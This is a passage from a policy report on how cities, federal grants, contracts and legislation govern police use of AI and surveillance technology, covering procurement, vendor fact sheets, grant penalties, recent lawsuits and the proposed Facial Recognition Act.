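In 2017, the Justice Department required police forces with 25 or fewer officers to finish a body camera policy before they could spend most of a $50,000 grant. The department had trouble meeting that standard itself in 2021. As it prepared to put cameras on its own agents, its inspector general warned that the department and its agencies lacked policies and were not ready, according to Route Fifty's *DOJ to Help Rural and Tribal Law Enforcement Agencies Buy Body-Worn Cameras* (2021). The deputy attorney general then planned to review and finalize the agencies' policies over the following weeks.

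The federal government can order its own officers to wear cameras without using a grant. President Biden's 2022 policing order directed federal law enforcement agencies to adopt camera policies. President Trump has since revoked that order, so agencies can keep their cameras but it no longer requires them to. By contrast, a town that accepted a camera grant in fiscal 2024 still has to deliver the policy it agreed to.

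The camera grants can't fill this gap for immigration agents. The bureau can require a town to write rules for its own officers' cameras, but those rules don't apply to ICE agents working beside those officers. Only the Department of Homeland Security, the president, Congress or a court can require ICE agents to wear cameras.

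## What cities obtain from AI vendors by contract

A police department that buys software with city money has no federal grant conditions to meet. State and local laws may still apply, but most of what the vendor owes the city depends on the contract. In some cities, a department can buy AI without anyone outside it reading that contract first.

### How AI gets into a city

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities about how their governments buy AI. Competitive bidding is the most thorough route it describes. The city publishes a request for proposals describing what it wants, and vendors respond in writing. Employees score the responses, the best vendors give demonstrations, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. In one technology purchase, ten employees scored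 every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as its project plan and its team's qualifications. In some cities, the council must then approve the contract.

The other routes are quicker, and most of them leave out somebody who might have asked how accurate the software is.

| Route | How it works | What the city may skip |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive bidding | Vendors answer the city's questions and compete on score | Nothing, if someone thinks to ask about AI |
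| Cooperative purchasing | The city adopts a contract that another government negotiated | Its own questions and contract terms |
| Sole-source or emergency purchase | The city deals with one vendor | Comparison with competitors |
| Small purchase | An employee pays with a government card, under a dollar limit | The purchasing office, the lawyers and often the IT staff |
| Free tool, trial or donation | The city pays nothing | Any review that starts with spending |
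| Renewal or update | A current vendor adds AI to a product the city already has | A fresh review of the product |

Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities get most of their AI by routes other than bidding. The study can't give a reliable percentage, because its sample skewed toward large cities and the researchers reached them through personal contacts, but state contracts show a similar pattern. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) examined more than 600 state AI contracts compiled by EPIC. More than four in five came through a single cooperative program, NASPO ValuePoint, in which one state runs the competition and other governments adopt the result. This saves a small city a lot of work, but if the lead state didn't ask for accuracy figures, dozens of other governments may go without them.

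Cities let employees make small purchases without review so that reviewers can concentrate on expensive ones. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that the dollar limits exist to "triage risk". That works for office chairs, but an AI system's price is a poor guide to the harm it can do. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that lacked a proper process for getting consent to collect data, and the vendor could have used residents' information to improve its models. Palantir, a data analysis company, donated its predictive policing technology to New Orleans.

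Cities differ in how they review technology purchases. In one large city, departments such as the police don't have to consult the IT staff before buying technology. Another centrally reviews every vendor arrangement, including donations. The City of San José says it requires an AI review for all new technology purchases that involve AI. Its privacy office approves low-risk requests quickly and saves the full assessment for high-risk ones. Kim and Kesari note that the office does this without a dedicated budget line.

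### A council that didn't know it had bought a drone

A council vote doesn't guarantee that anyone has examined the technology. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump 2016) traces how Seattle's police acquired a surveillance drone. In 2008 the city council authorized the police chief to accept about $3.6 million from the Department of Homeland Security to train first responders for terrorist attacks. The ordinance did not mention a drone. In 2010 the police acquired one with about $82,500 of the money.

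Council members found out about the drones from the news in 2012, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the Federal Aviation Administration for records of drone flights. One member, Nick Licata, recalled asking where the drones had come from and being told, "oh, you approved it two years ago."

The drone weighed just over two pounds, flew for about ten minutes and was too loud for secret surveillance. Crump doubts that it threatened civil liberties or helped the police much. The mayor still ended the program because of public anger. In 2013 the council passed an ordinance requiring city agencies to get council approval before deploying surveillance technology and to submit a plan for collecting, keeping, using and sharing the data.

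Crump found similar gaps in two California cities. Oakland's council spent two minutes reviewing a center that would link the city's surveillance systems, and elected officials in San Diego were only dimly aware that a regional agency they supervised had built a face recognition system. Crump picked the three cities because good records existed, so they don't show how often such gaps occur. Grant-funded purchases are common, though. In one year, 113 state and local governments bought license plate readers with JAG money, and 619 bought cameras for cars or officers. None of the laws authorizing the grants in her three cases required elected officials to help choose the equipment.

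### The GovAI Coalition's fact sheet

A city that reviews a purchase needs facts about the software, but vendors don't always supply them. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes an agency comparing bids for translation software. One vendor refused to share its accuracy figure, claiming the figure was proprietary.

San José's staff had the same trouble with questions about privacy and data. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, they shared their experiences with other governments and in November 2023 held the first meeting of what became the GovAI Coalition, with about 50 agencies. By June 2026 the coalition had members in 900 agencies. Doty, one of the two writers who describe the translation case, works on AI for San José.

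The coalition's best-known tool is a form for vendors, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*. Vendors use it to describe, among other things:

- the data they trained and tested the system on, and whether they obtained the training data legally
- how they measure performance, and the current results
- the conditions in which the system performs poorly
- the system's biases and how they manage them
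- any settings the customer can change, and the defaults
- how often they update the model, and whether a customer can stay on the old one

These are good questions for a police department to ask. A face recognition vendor that truthfully answered the one about poor conditions would have to cover blurry images and masks, which mattered in the St. Louis case.

### What vendors left out of 39 fact sheets

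For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues collected 39 fact sheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Two of the researchers scored the sheets with a Center for Democracy & Technology rubric for judging the transparency of government AI. They matched the rubric's topics to the form's 23 open-ended questions, then independently scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive) and settled disagreements by discussion.

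Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 earned the top score. They did much worse on training data, where 22 earned the lowest score, ten the middle one and seven the top. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Another reported training on "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed.

Twenty-one vendors gave no performance results, though eighteen of them named a measure, such as accuracy. Others gave a number that a buyer can't interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the vendors that reported results used a public dataset. Suppose two face recognition vendors each claim 90 percent accuracy, but one tested its software on booking photos and the other on stills from shop cameras. The second result is far more impressive, but a purchasing officer couldn't tell that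 from the fact sheets alone.

Many vendors saw the form as advertising. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Where the form called for performance measures, some vendors reported business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time. Such figures are useful, but they don't show a buyer how many errors the reports contain.

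The 39 sheets came from vendors willing to fill in the form, so the market as a whole is probably less forthcoming. The products included permitting tools, chatbots and software for detecting urban blight, and police vendors might do better or worse. Kuehnert and colleagues also found that officials could treat a vague answer as a reason to ask another question, and that some vendors told officials more once the two sides trusted each other. The researchers, who worked with the coalition's leadership, advise it not to certify products based on fact sheets alone, and recommend adding independent audits, pilots and tests.

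### Putting the answers into a contract

A vendor has more reason to answer accurately if a wrong answer breaches its contract, so the coalition wrote standard clauses that a city can attach to a purchase. Gehami, Doty and Jacquez (2024), who presented the draft to members, said it would give agencies "more teeth on AI-specific issues".

The District of Columbia's *AI Procurement Handbook* contains an addendum with nearly the same headings. Under its terms:

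- The vendor confirms that its fact sheet is accurate and updates it every year, and within 30 days of any substantive change to the system.
- The vendor gives the District a way to monitor the system's accuracy.
- District staff can override anything the system produces.
- The District can audit the vendor, including relevant subcontractors, at no extra cost.
- The vendor uses the District's data only as the contract allows, and deletes or returns it at the end.
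- The vendor must stop using an AI system immediately if the District asks. If it doesn't promptly resolve an incident, the District can give it ten days to fix the problem.

The addendum overrides any conflicting license terms. A vendor that violates it commits a material breach, which is normally grounds for ending the contract. The audit term could also apply to a company that supplies the matching algorithm inside another company's product, which would fill a gap in federal purchasing.

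Few governments have terms like these. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77 percent were boilerplate, such as clauses on events beyond anyone's control. About 5.3 percent concerned transparency, including audit rights, and 2.4 percent, or about 90 provisions, concerned fairness and accountability. At least roughly 125 of the 215 contracts therefore had no provision on fairness and accountability.

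Some of these omissions have harmed people. Michigan's contract for software to detect unemployment fraud had no meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits, according to Kim and Kesari. Between 2013 and 2015, the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud.

Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to pick the clauses that mattered most to them instead of adopting the coalition's whole set. The clauses have no effect on a purchase that the city doesn't negotiate. An employee who signs up for a cheap subscription accepts the vendor's terms, and a city that adopts another government's contract often takes it unchanged.

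### Features that arrive after the purchase

Vendors can also add AI to a product years after a city has reviewed it. The state contracts in EPIC's dataset ran for seven years on average. Pitt Cyber's *Procuring Public Sector AI*, a guide for local governments, gives the example of Microsoft adding its Copilot assistant to software that governments already use.

City employees told Johnson and colleagues that some vendors refused to let them opt out of new AI features or of having their data used to train AI. Six interviewees described trouble disabling features in software their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with Zoom's AI notetaker. It could do so because there are other ways to hold meetings, but a police department with years of evidence in one company's storage system would find it much harder to leave.

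A hypothetical police department signs a seven-year contract for body cameras. The city reviews the cameras, and the department writes a policy on when officers must record. In the third year, the vendor adds a tool that drafts an officer's report from the camera's audio. The city hasn't bought anything new, so nobody may think to start a review. But the department now has to decide whether officers must disclose that software wrote the first draft, whether the system keeps that draft after the officer edits it, and whether the vendor may train its AI on the recordings.

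If nobody chooses the settings, the vendor's defaults apply. If the default is to delete each draft once the officer submits the report, a defense lawyer who later finds a mistake can't tell whether the officer or the software made it, and neither can the department. Changing the setting afterward won't bring back the deleted drafts.

The District's addendum would help, but perhaps not quickly enough, because the vendor has up to 30 days after a change to update its fact sheet. A department that files 50 reports a day could file up to 1,500 in that time, so it needs notice before the change.

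An update that adds face matching would be a bigger change, because it would let a camera that only records compare passersby with a watchlist. The city would then have the problems that New Orleans had with live alerts, on equipment that its council approved for recording. A local ban might apply, but without one, the contract may be the only document that could require the vendor to ask the city first.

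### Five terms worth asking for

A city could cover most of these problems with five short terms. Each answers something that has already gone wrong.

1. *The city may test the system on its own cases and inspect the vendor's relevant records at no extra charge.* One city's gunshot detection vendor supplied neither evaluations nor advice on how to assess the system, so the staff had to invent their own measures.
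2. *The vendor gives 60 days' written notice of any new AI feature or model, and a new feature stays off until the city turns it on in writing.* Vendors have refused to let cities opt out of new features.
3. *The system logs who used each AI feature, when and with what result. It keeps every AI-written draft, and the city can export all of this at any time.* Few police departments keep records of their face searches, and some vendors have refused to give cities data about the cities' own employees and residents.
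4. *The vendor uses the city's data only to provide the service, does not train AI on it, and deletes it when the contract ends.* Three interviewees described vendors that wouldn't let their cities opt out of AI training.
5. *The city may switch off any AI feature immediately, and may end the contract without penalty if the vendor breaks these terms. The vendor must then hand over the city's data in a format that other systems can read.* Several cities struggled to break ties with vendors that had let them down.

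The notice term probably matters most, since a city can't test or log a feature that it doesn't know about. The District's addendum also provides the right to switch a feature off immediately. That right is essential for a tool like face matching, because a faulty tool could lead to someone being jailed before a ten-day repair period ran out.

These terms bind only the vendor, so they wouldn't stop a department from arresting someone on a match alone. But a city could also require software that rejects poor images or displays, beside every match, the rule that a match is only a lead.

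### What vendors object to

Vendors have some good reasons to resist disclosure. What they write to a government may become public under open records laws, and one vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that it "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another described its methods as "our edge". Many vendors also build on a larger company's model and can't promise to disclose what data that company used, because they don't know.

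Special terms for each city also cost money to negotiate and follow. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* advises governments to keep contracts short and clear, and warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or sink them. The District's addendum seems to risk this problem because it requires the vendor to cover certain legal claims against the District even when the District's own negligence helped cause them. A small company might sensibly decline to bid on those terms. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents federal contractors, made a similar complaint about a draft federal AI clause, calling it overly broad and saying it could discourage contractors from using AI.

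Trade secrecy is a strong argument for withholding a vendor's methods but a weak one for withholding results, because a city can measure how often the product is wrong without the vendor's code. If a city checks 100 gunshot alerts and officers find evidence of gunfire at 60 of the locations, the system's true rate of confirmed alerts is probably between 50 and 70 percent. That range is precise enough to show that a claim of 90 percent doesn't describe what officers will find, although the test wouldn't count the shots the system missed.

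### When the vendor still refuses

During competitive bidding, a city can penalize vendors that won't explain how they test and monitor their systems. The District's handbook gives technical quality up to 75 points and price up to 25. A vendor that doesn't address a factor gets zero for it, and the lowest bidder gets all the price points. If 25 of the technical points are for explaining testing and monitoring, a vendor that skips this part, earns four-fifths of the other 50 points and offers the lowest price scores 40 + 25 = 65. A competitor that earns four-fifths of all 75 technical points would score 60 + 5 = 65 even if it charged five times as much. The District isn't bound by the totals, but an official would probably be reluctant to pick the vendor that didn't answer.

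A city's threat to switch vendors only works if there is a competitor. Police agencies buy surveillance technology in highly concentrated markets, according to a post on the legal blog Balkinization (2018). Replacing a vendor also means retraining officers and moving evidence.

What a city obtains also depends on whether its reviewers can block a purchase. Johnson and colleagues interviewed an official, whom they call Rebecca, in a city where no AI purchase could go ahead without a review. When a vendor told her that basic performance information was proprietary, she refused the purchase. Reviewers elsewhere could only advise, and many purchases went through even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

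Cities have more influence over vendors when they ask for the same terms. Polsky and Doty point out that technology companies don't want to build different products for Los Angeles and San Francisco, so a demand that many governments share is cheaper for a vendor to meet and riskier to refuse. Cooperative purchasing could help, because although it spreads weak terms when the first government negotiates badly, it would spread strong ones just as easily. The GovAI Coalition (2025) reports that by August 2025 its members had submitted more than 100 contracts that other agencies could use. How much this helps depends on whether those contracts include the AI clauses.

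Testing is harder to share. Seven of the 19 employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed thought vendors should monitor performance, although vendors have little reason to report bad results. Johnson and colleagues argue that governments should do most of this work themselves. A town with one IT employee probably can't, but it could ask a larger neighbor for its test results if both use the same version of the product.

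## Funding penalties and the courts

A city's contract binds one vendor at a time, so people who want a rule to reach every police department often propose a funding penalty, which takes some grant money from governments that ignore the rule. Congress has attached such penalties to Justice Department grants at least three times, to get states to register sex offenders, report deaths in custody and prevent prison rape.

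### Three laws with a penalty attached

The Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act of 2006 sets minimum standards for state registries, such as how long people stay registered and how often they must appear in person. Since fiscal 2012, the Justice Department has cut JAG money by 10 percent for states that haven't substantially implemented the standards. GAO counted 16 compliant states in a 2013 report, and a decade later there were about 18.

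Many states decided that complying would cost more than the penalty. The Justice Policy Institute, an advocacy group critical of the law, estimated in 2008 that California would have to spend about $59 million to comply, roughly 27 times the $2.2 million a year it would lose if it didn't. The estimate was rough, but even a large error would leave compliance more expensive than years of penalties. Some states also objected to registering juveniles, or preferred to classify people by assessed risk instead of by offense.

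The Death in Custody Reporting Act of 2013 requires states that receive JAG money to report everyone who dies during an arrest or in jail or prison. The attorney general may cut a state's grant by up to 10 percent if it fails to report. GAO told a Senate subcommittee in September 2022 that the Justice Department had not yet determined which states complied, so it had penalized none of them. GAO also found nearly 1,000 deaths in one year that states had not reported, and 70 percent of the records it examined lacked at least one required item.

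The department had better data before it relied on this law, when its statistics bureau ran a voluntary survey of deaths in custody that every state prison system and nearly every jail answered. Under the new system, state grant agencies had to collect the information from sheriffs and police chiefs they didn't control. States complained more about this lack of authority than about the cost.

The Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003 led to national standards for prisons and jails, which the Justice Department issued in 2012. A governor could certify that the state fully complied, or give an assurance that it would spend 5 percent of certain department grants on reaching compliance. A state that did neither lost 5 percent of those grants. The department estimated that full compliance across the country would cost $6.9 billion between 2012 and 2026.

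In 2014, the first year, two states certified full compliance, and a handful of governors refused either to certify or to give an assurance. One of them, Rick Perry of Texas, objected to the cost of keeping 17-year-olds apart from adult inmates and to limits on female officers supervising men. By the early 2020s, around 20 states certified full compliance. The penalty alone probably doesn't explain this rise, since a state could avoid it for years by giving an assurance. The standards also require an outside auditor, certified by the department, to inspect every facility once every three years, so prison officials had someone specific to satisfy.

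### What the penalties are worth

Pennsylvania's fiscal 2024 JAG award of $6,235,447 shows what these percentages come to.

| Law | Share at risk | Loss on Pennsylvania's award | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison rape | 5 percent | $311,772 | Applied to governors who refused both options; compliance rose |
| Sex offender registration | 10 percent | $623,545 | Applied every year since 2012; compliance hardly moved |
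| Deaths in custody | Up to 10 percent | Up to $623,545 | Not applied as of 2022; reports incomplete |

These sums are illustrations, not amounts that Pennsylvania lost. The prison rape penalty covers only money that would go to prisons, though it also applies to grants other than JAG.

Suppose a state's officials care only about money. They will comply if p × r × G is greater than C, where p is the chance that the department applies the penalty, r is the share it takes, G is the grant and C is the yearly cost of complying. If a 10 percent penalty were certain, Pennsylvania would comply with any rule that cost less than $623,545 a year. If the department applied the penalty only one year in ten, the limit would drop to $62,354, which might not pay for one employee. Doubling the penalty to 20 percent would raise the limit only to about $125,000, so it is hard to make up for rare enforcement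 with a larger penalty.

The formula leaves out other things officials care about. A governor may comply because voters expect it, or refuse on principle and accept the penalty. The formula also leaves out what happens to the withheld money. Under the sex offender law, the department can return the withheld 10 percent to a state that spends it on compliance, and the assurance option under the prison rape law works similarly. These provisions are sensible, since a state that needs to buy a new database to comply will not do so sooner with less money. But they also let a state stay out of compliance for years and lose little.

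Penalties have worked better elsewhere. In 1984 Congress told states to raise their drinking age to 21 or lose 5 percent of certain highway money, and later 10 percent. By 1988 every state had done so. Highway grants were far larger than JAG. The condition was also easy to meet, because a legislature had to pass only one law, and federal officials could check compliance by reading it. Rules on how detectives use a face recognition match are much more like the prison standards, since thousands of people have to follow them every day, mostly unobserved.

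### Why agencies seldom cut the money

A grant office has few staff for many recipients, and proving that a recipient broke a condition takes time. In civil rights enforcement, for example, the department has conducted about one investigation or review for every 200 awards.

Cutting a grant also hurts people who had no part in the violation. JAG pays for drug courts and victim services as well as police equipment, so a state that fails to report its jail deaths might lose funding for a counselor. Governors and members of Congress will complain about lost services far more often than about missing reports. Grant officials, whose job is to fund useful projects, have little to gain from that dispute.

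The legal scholar Eloise Pasachoff (2014) defends funding cut-offs against these objections in *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*. She argues that an agency can withhold part of the money, target the part of the program that broke the rule, and restore the funds once the recipient complies, whereas critics picture it ending a whole program at once. A credible threat also gives both sides a reason to negotiate, so an agency that is willing to cut funds may rarely have to. Courts have also made it harder for private citizens to enforce grant conditions, so often only the agency can do it.

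Her view has some historical support. In the late 1960s, federal officials cut off money to many segregated school districts in the South, and the threat helped desegregate schools that had resisted court rulings for a decade. The three Justice Department laws don't disprove her view, because the department never really tried the approach she describes. It applied one penalty automatically, at a level many states could afford, and left another unused.

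### What the Constitution allows

The Supreme Court set out the main limits in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), when it upheld the drinking age condition. That case and later rulings set four tests that matter for police grants.

- *Congress must state the condition clearly.* A state can't knowingly accept terms that it has no way to learn about beforehand.
- *The condition must relate to the purpose of the money.* The Court accepted that a drinking age had to do with highway safety, which suggests a fairly loose connection is enough.
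- *Congress must have authorized it.* The executive branch can't add whatever terms it likes to a grant that Congress created.
- *The pressure must not become coercion.* In 2012 the Court ruled that Congress couldn't threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget.

The last test would not prevent stiffer JAG penalties. Pennsylvania spends more than $40 billion a year from its general fund, so a loss of $623,545 is less than 0.002 percent of that spending. Even if Congress withdrew the whole grant, the state would lose a far smaller share of its budget than was at stake in the Medicaid case.

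A bigger legal problem is whether Congress authorized the condition. In 2017 the first Trump administration required JAG recipients to give immigration agents access to jails and notice of releases. Most of the federal appeals courts that considered these terms ruled that Congress had not given the Justice Department power to impose them, but the appeals court in New York upheld them. The Biden administration dropped the terms before the Supreme Court ruled on them. Any future AI condition would face the same question. A penalty that Congress writes into a statute, like the 10 percent reductions, is legally secure, but a city can more easily challenge a condition that grant officials draft themselves, like the JAG face recognition condition.

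### The 2025 and 2026 lawsuits

The current disputes mostly concern grants from the Office of Community Oriented Policing Services (COPS), which has given cities more than $20 billion since 1994, largely to hire officers. In October 2025, San Francisco, Santa Clara and Tucson sued over new terms on their grants, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Cities Sue Trump Over Conditions on Local Policing Grants* (2025).

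San Francisco's award offered $6,250,000 toward 50 new officers, with the city paying another $18,064,100. San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Accept and Expend Grant*, the ordinance accepting the money, reproduces the award's terms. One term let the city spend the money only if it complied with 8 U.S.C. § 1373, a federal law that bars local governments from restricting the sharing of immigration status with federal agencies. That term also covered subrecipients "at any tier". Another term was a civil rights certification that singles out diversity programs and carries liability under the False Claims Act. The Office of Justice Programs also put this certification in its 2026 terms. A third term required compliance with all presidential memoranda and executive orders.

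San Francisco obtained a preliminary injunction on January 21, 2026 that stops the department from enforcing the challenged conditions while the case continues. The ordinance lists the diversity certification and the executive order term among those conditions. The city then accepted the grant with the blocked terms struck out, and its lawyers planned to seek a permanent ruling.

Chicago and Saint Paul filed a similar suit on November 12, 2025, twelve days before their deadline to accept. In their *Complaint* (2025), they object to the same three terms and to a restriction on how they may use the money. Chicago had $6.25 million at stake for 50 officers, and Saint Paul had $85,502 for a downtown homelessness project. Chicago forbids its employees to spend time answering immigration agents' questions about someone in custody, and Saint Paul bars its police from using their authority solely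 to check immigration status. Both cities argue that residents report crimes more readily when they don't fear that the police will pass on their details.

The cities' objection to the executive order term is the most relevant to AI. They read the term as a promise to obey orders the president has not yet written, which seems hard to reconcile with the requirement that conditions be clear in advance. If the courts allowed it, though, a president could bind every COPS recipient to the lead-only rule by signing one order, and the next president could cancel it with another.

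The False Claims Act certification would carry a much heavier penalty than a 10 percent reduction. Under that law, the government can recover up to three times its losses, and a private whistleblower can start the case. If a court treated San Francisco's entire grant as the loss, the city could owe $18.75 million. Whistleblowers also help make up for the shortage of staff, because someone inside a police department may know about a violation that no grant officer would find. But if a funder required the same certification for face recognition, cities would have a strong reason to refuse it unless the underlying rule were clear, because misunderstanding the rule could lead to years of litigation.

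The department can also favor some applicants instead of imposing a condition. For its 2026 COPS grants, worth about $700 million, it promised "priority consideration" to places that cooperate with immigration enforcement, according to Michigan Public's *The Justice Department is linking public safety money to immigration enforcement* (2026). A preference is easier to defend in court than a condition. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected Los Angeles's challenge to a similar preference in the same program, partly because applicants could win grants without qualifying for it. By the same reasoning, a preference for police departments that test their software would probably be lawful.

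### Model Cities

The nearly $300 million Model Cities Initiative is the largest recent test of what police will accept in return for technology. The Justice Department had chosen four jurisdictions by November 4, 2026 (Roebuck, 2026, *DOJ announces nearly $300M for hiring, technology and crime reduction*). An equal split would give each about $75 million, or 12 times what Pennsylvania received from JAG in fiscal 2024. The department says a single round of JAG awards for the entire country came to almost $290 million.

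Under the Justice Department's call for applications, *Department of Justice FY 2026 Model Cities Initiative (MCI)*, applicants could request money for AI systems, license plate readers, drones and real-time crime centers. The mayor or another senior official had to certify compliance with section 1373, and the department would reject any application without that form. It would not fund any activity that "impedes or hinders" immigration enforcement, including by failing to honor requests from the Department of Homeland Security. Winners would also have to agree to repay some of the cost if federal officers intervened during a future surge in crime or disorder, so a city's final bill is hard to predict.

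None of the five eligibility requirements concerns how a city will test its AI or limit its use. In June, Biometric Update's *US DoJ ‘Model Cities’ initiative links policing technology to federal enforcement priorities* noted that the department had not yet detailed the privacy, auditing or data retention rules for the technology it would fund. The department may have added such rules to individual awards.

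The initiative has unusually good tools for enforcing such rules. Its awards are cooperative agreements, which keep the federal agency involved in the work. According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice FY2026 Model Cities Initiative Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the department approves each city's subrecipients, implementation plan and budget, and releases money "as milestones are completed". One milestone could be a face recognition policy reviewed by an outsider, much like the early body camera grants. With only four recipients, the department should have enough staff to enforce such a requirement.

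Previous administrations also used grants to advance their own priorities. Michigan Public reported that the Obama administration gave extra consideration to police departments that wanted to build trust with residents, and the Biden administration favored community programs against violence. Amy Solomon, a former head of the Office of Justice Programs, told Michigan Public that Model Cities was "highly unusual" because the Justice Department appeared to be skipping the standard review by outside experts. That distinction is fair, but anyone who builds a stronger funding lever for AI safety has to expect the next administration to use it for something else, or against the original rule.

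### Cities that decline

Some cities that wanted the money decided not to apply for it. In August 2026, members of Charlotte's city council told their police chief and city manager that they didn't want to apply because they worried about more federal law enforcement in the city (WSOC-TV, *Charlotte leaders reject DOJ Model Cities Initiative over federal concerns*, 2026). New Orleans announced on August 31 that it wouldn't apply either, despite a budget crisis. Residents and a local privacy group had campaigned against the grant for weeks (Ludwig, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”*, 2026).

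It would be odd to call this erosion, because elected officials read the terms, heard from residents and refused, and voters can judge them for it. The same applies to a state that keeps its own risk-based system for sex offenders and openly accepts the 10 percent penalty. For such a state the penalty is a price, and paying it is a lawful choice about how to protect people. Local officials may also know things that federal drafters don't, and if the federal rule turns out to be wrong, some places will have tried something else.

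The defense is weaker when nobody decided to drop the requirement. Virginia's old template for grant conditions probably left out the face recognition condition by accident, so no official had to justify the change. The defense is even weaker when the people who bear the risk have little say. Few voters would choose to leave jail deaths uncounted, but a dead prisoner's family has little power over a sheriff who doesn't want to do the paperwork.

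In *The Federal Government's Role in Local Policing*, the legal scholars Friedman, Harmon and Heydari (2023) argue for federal action because many states and localities, in their view, lack the capacity or the will to fix serious problems in policing. They list unregulated surveillance technology among the areas that need minimum national standards. They also hold the federal government partly responsible, since its money and equipment shape what local police do. This seems right for technology bought with federal grants, because asking a city to be careful with a face recognition system that the Justice Department paid for intrudes little on the city.

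Cities with strong views will refuse grant terms they dislike, and a careless department can buy the software with its own money. A rule for everyone therefore needs a statute that applies with or without a grant.

### The Facial Recognition Act

Representative Ted Lieu proposed the *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2025. If a state or local government failed to "substantially" comply in one fiscal year, the attorney general would have to cut its JAG award by 15 percent in the next. Most of the bill's force, however, would come from its other provisions.

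The bill's main rules are much stricter than condition 50:

- Police need a court order to search a database of identified people, with exceptions such as emergencies, missing children and people already under arrest. The crime must be a serious violent felony, and other ways of identifying the suspect must have failed or be unlikely to work.
- A match can't be the sole basis for probable cause.
- Police may not run face recognition on body camera footage, track people with it or use it to enforce immigration law.
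- Every agency logs its searches and submits data each year to an independent state auditor. If the auditor finds a violation, the agency must stop using the technology until it has corrected the problem.
- Systems must pass federal accuracy tests, and an independent body must test them each year under field conditions.

The court order would have prevented many of the searches that went wrong. Robert Williams's case involved stolen watches and Alain Vizcay Osorio's involved check fraud, and neither crime is a serious violent felony. The rule on probable cause would do less, because it does not address the photo lineup gap that Detroit's settlement closed.

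Judging by the record of the three older laws, the 15 percent penalty would change little. Pennsylvania would lose $935,317, which may well be less than the cost of yearly audits and field tests for every department in the state that uses the software. A town with a direct award of $25,000 would lose $3,750. The word "substantially" also gives the attorney general wide discretion. The present Justice Department requires cooperation with immigration enforcement in its largest police grant, and it would judge whether cities obeyed a ban on using face recognition for immigration enforcement. The auditors would publish their findings and send them to the office that administers the federal courts, but wouldn't have to send them to the attorney general.

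The stronger remedies don't depend on grants. Courts would have to exclude evidence from an illegal search, and anyone whom police identified or tried to identify in violation of the act could sue for at least $50,000 per violation. For a government whose JAG award is below $333,333, a single successful lawsuit would cost more than the 15 percent reduction. Plaintiffs wouldn't need a federal official's permission to sue, and defense lawyers would have a strong incentive to look for violations. Officers who relied in good faith on a court order would have a complete defense.

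The bill has legal weaknesses, though. It would order state judges to file annual reports, state motor vehicle offices to post notices and states to arrange audits. These orders look vulnerable to the anti-commandeering doctrine. The exception for laws that regulate states and private actors alike may not help, since the bill is aimed at police. Congress could reduce this risk by making the duties conditions of JAG, but a state could then escape them by giving up the grant. The bill would also let people sue states for damages, which Congress can allow only in limited circumstances. Cities don't share the states' immunity, so suits against a city police department would be legally safer.

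Cities and states could keep stricter rules of their own, including outright bans, but they could not give people less protection than the federal terms require. This answers part of the argument for local choice.

Lawsuits work only if people learn that police searched for their face. The bill would require a "law enforcement agency" to give the candidate list, the probe photo and the court order to anyone it arrests after a search. But it defines that term as an agency of the United States, so a city police department could argue that it doesn't have to tell anyone. Adding "or of a state or local government" to the definition would probably do more for compliance than raising the penalty from 15 percent to 30.

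## Data-security rules that bind vendors

Police vendors already follow one federal rule that doesn't depend on grants. The FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Division runs the databases in which police look up wanted people, stolen cars, fingerprints and criminal records. Its CJIS Security Policy sets out how everyone who handles that information must protect it, including technicians who maintain a vendor's servers. The Pentagon has a similar rule for companies that hold its sensitive but unclassified information, and for their subcontractors. Neither rule is about AI, but both cover people and companies much further removed from the federal government than the federal AI rules do.

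### From the FBI to a vendor's technician

The policy covers information from the FBI's systems, including face recognition data. It reaches the vendor's staff in five steps:

1. The FBI publishes one text for the whole country. An advisory board that includes state and local officials approves changes, and then the FBI's director does.
2. One agency in each state manages the connection to the FBI's systems and agrees to enforce the policy there. That agency also passes on the news when the text changes. The FBI issued version 6.1 in late June 2026, and by July 24 the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) had gone to every agency on the state's police network. Texas DPS's *News Updates*, a web page from the state's public safety department, lists the changes for local police and posts summaries of a monthly security discussion.
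3. The local department signs an agreement with the state agency and names someone to be responsible for security.
4. The vendor signs the CJIS Security Addendum, a standard text that the US attorney general approved and that the department attaches to its contract. The addendum limits what the vendor may do with the information and lets the FBI suspend its access.
5. Each vendor employee who can see the information unencrypted passes a fingerprint-based background check, takes security training and personally signs a certification. The signature acknowledges that misuse can bring administrative and criminal penalties.

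Each party in this chain signs a document that names its own duties. A vendor's technician who has signed the certification can have little doubt about whom it binds, while a town police chief reading the JAG face recognition condition could be unsure. The city's purchasing officer also has less to do, because the addendum can be attached without negotiation.

The FBI's (2024) companion document lists each requirement with its priority and the date from which auditors can impose sanctions. For cloud services, it also shows which duties belong to the police agency and which to the provider.

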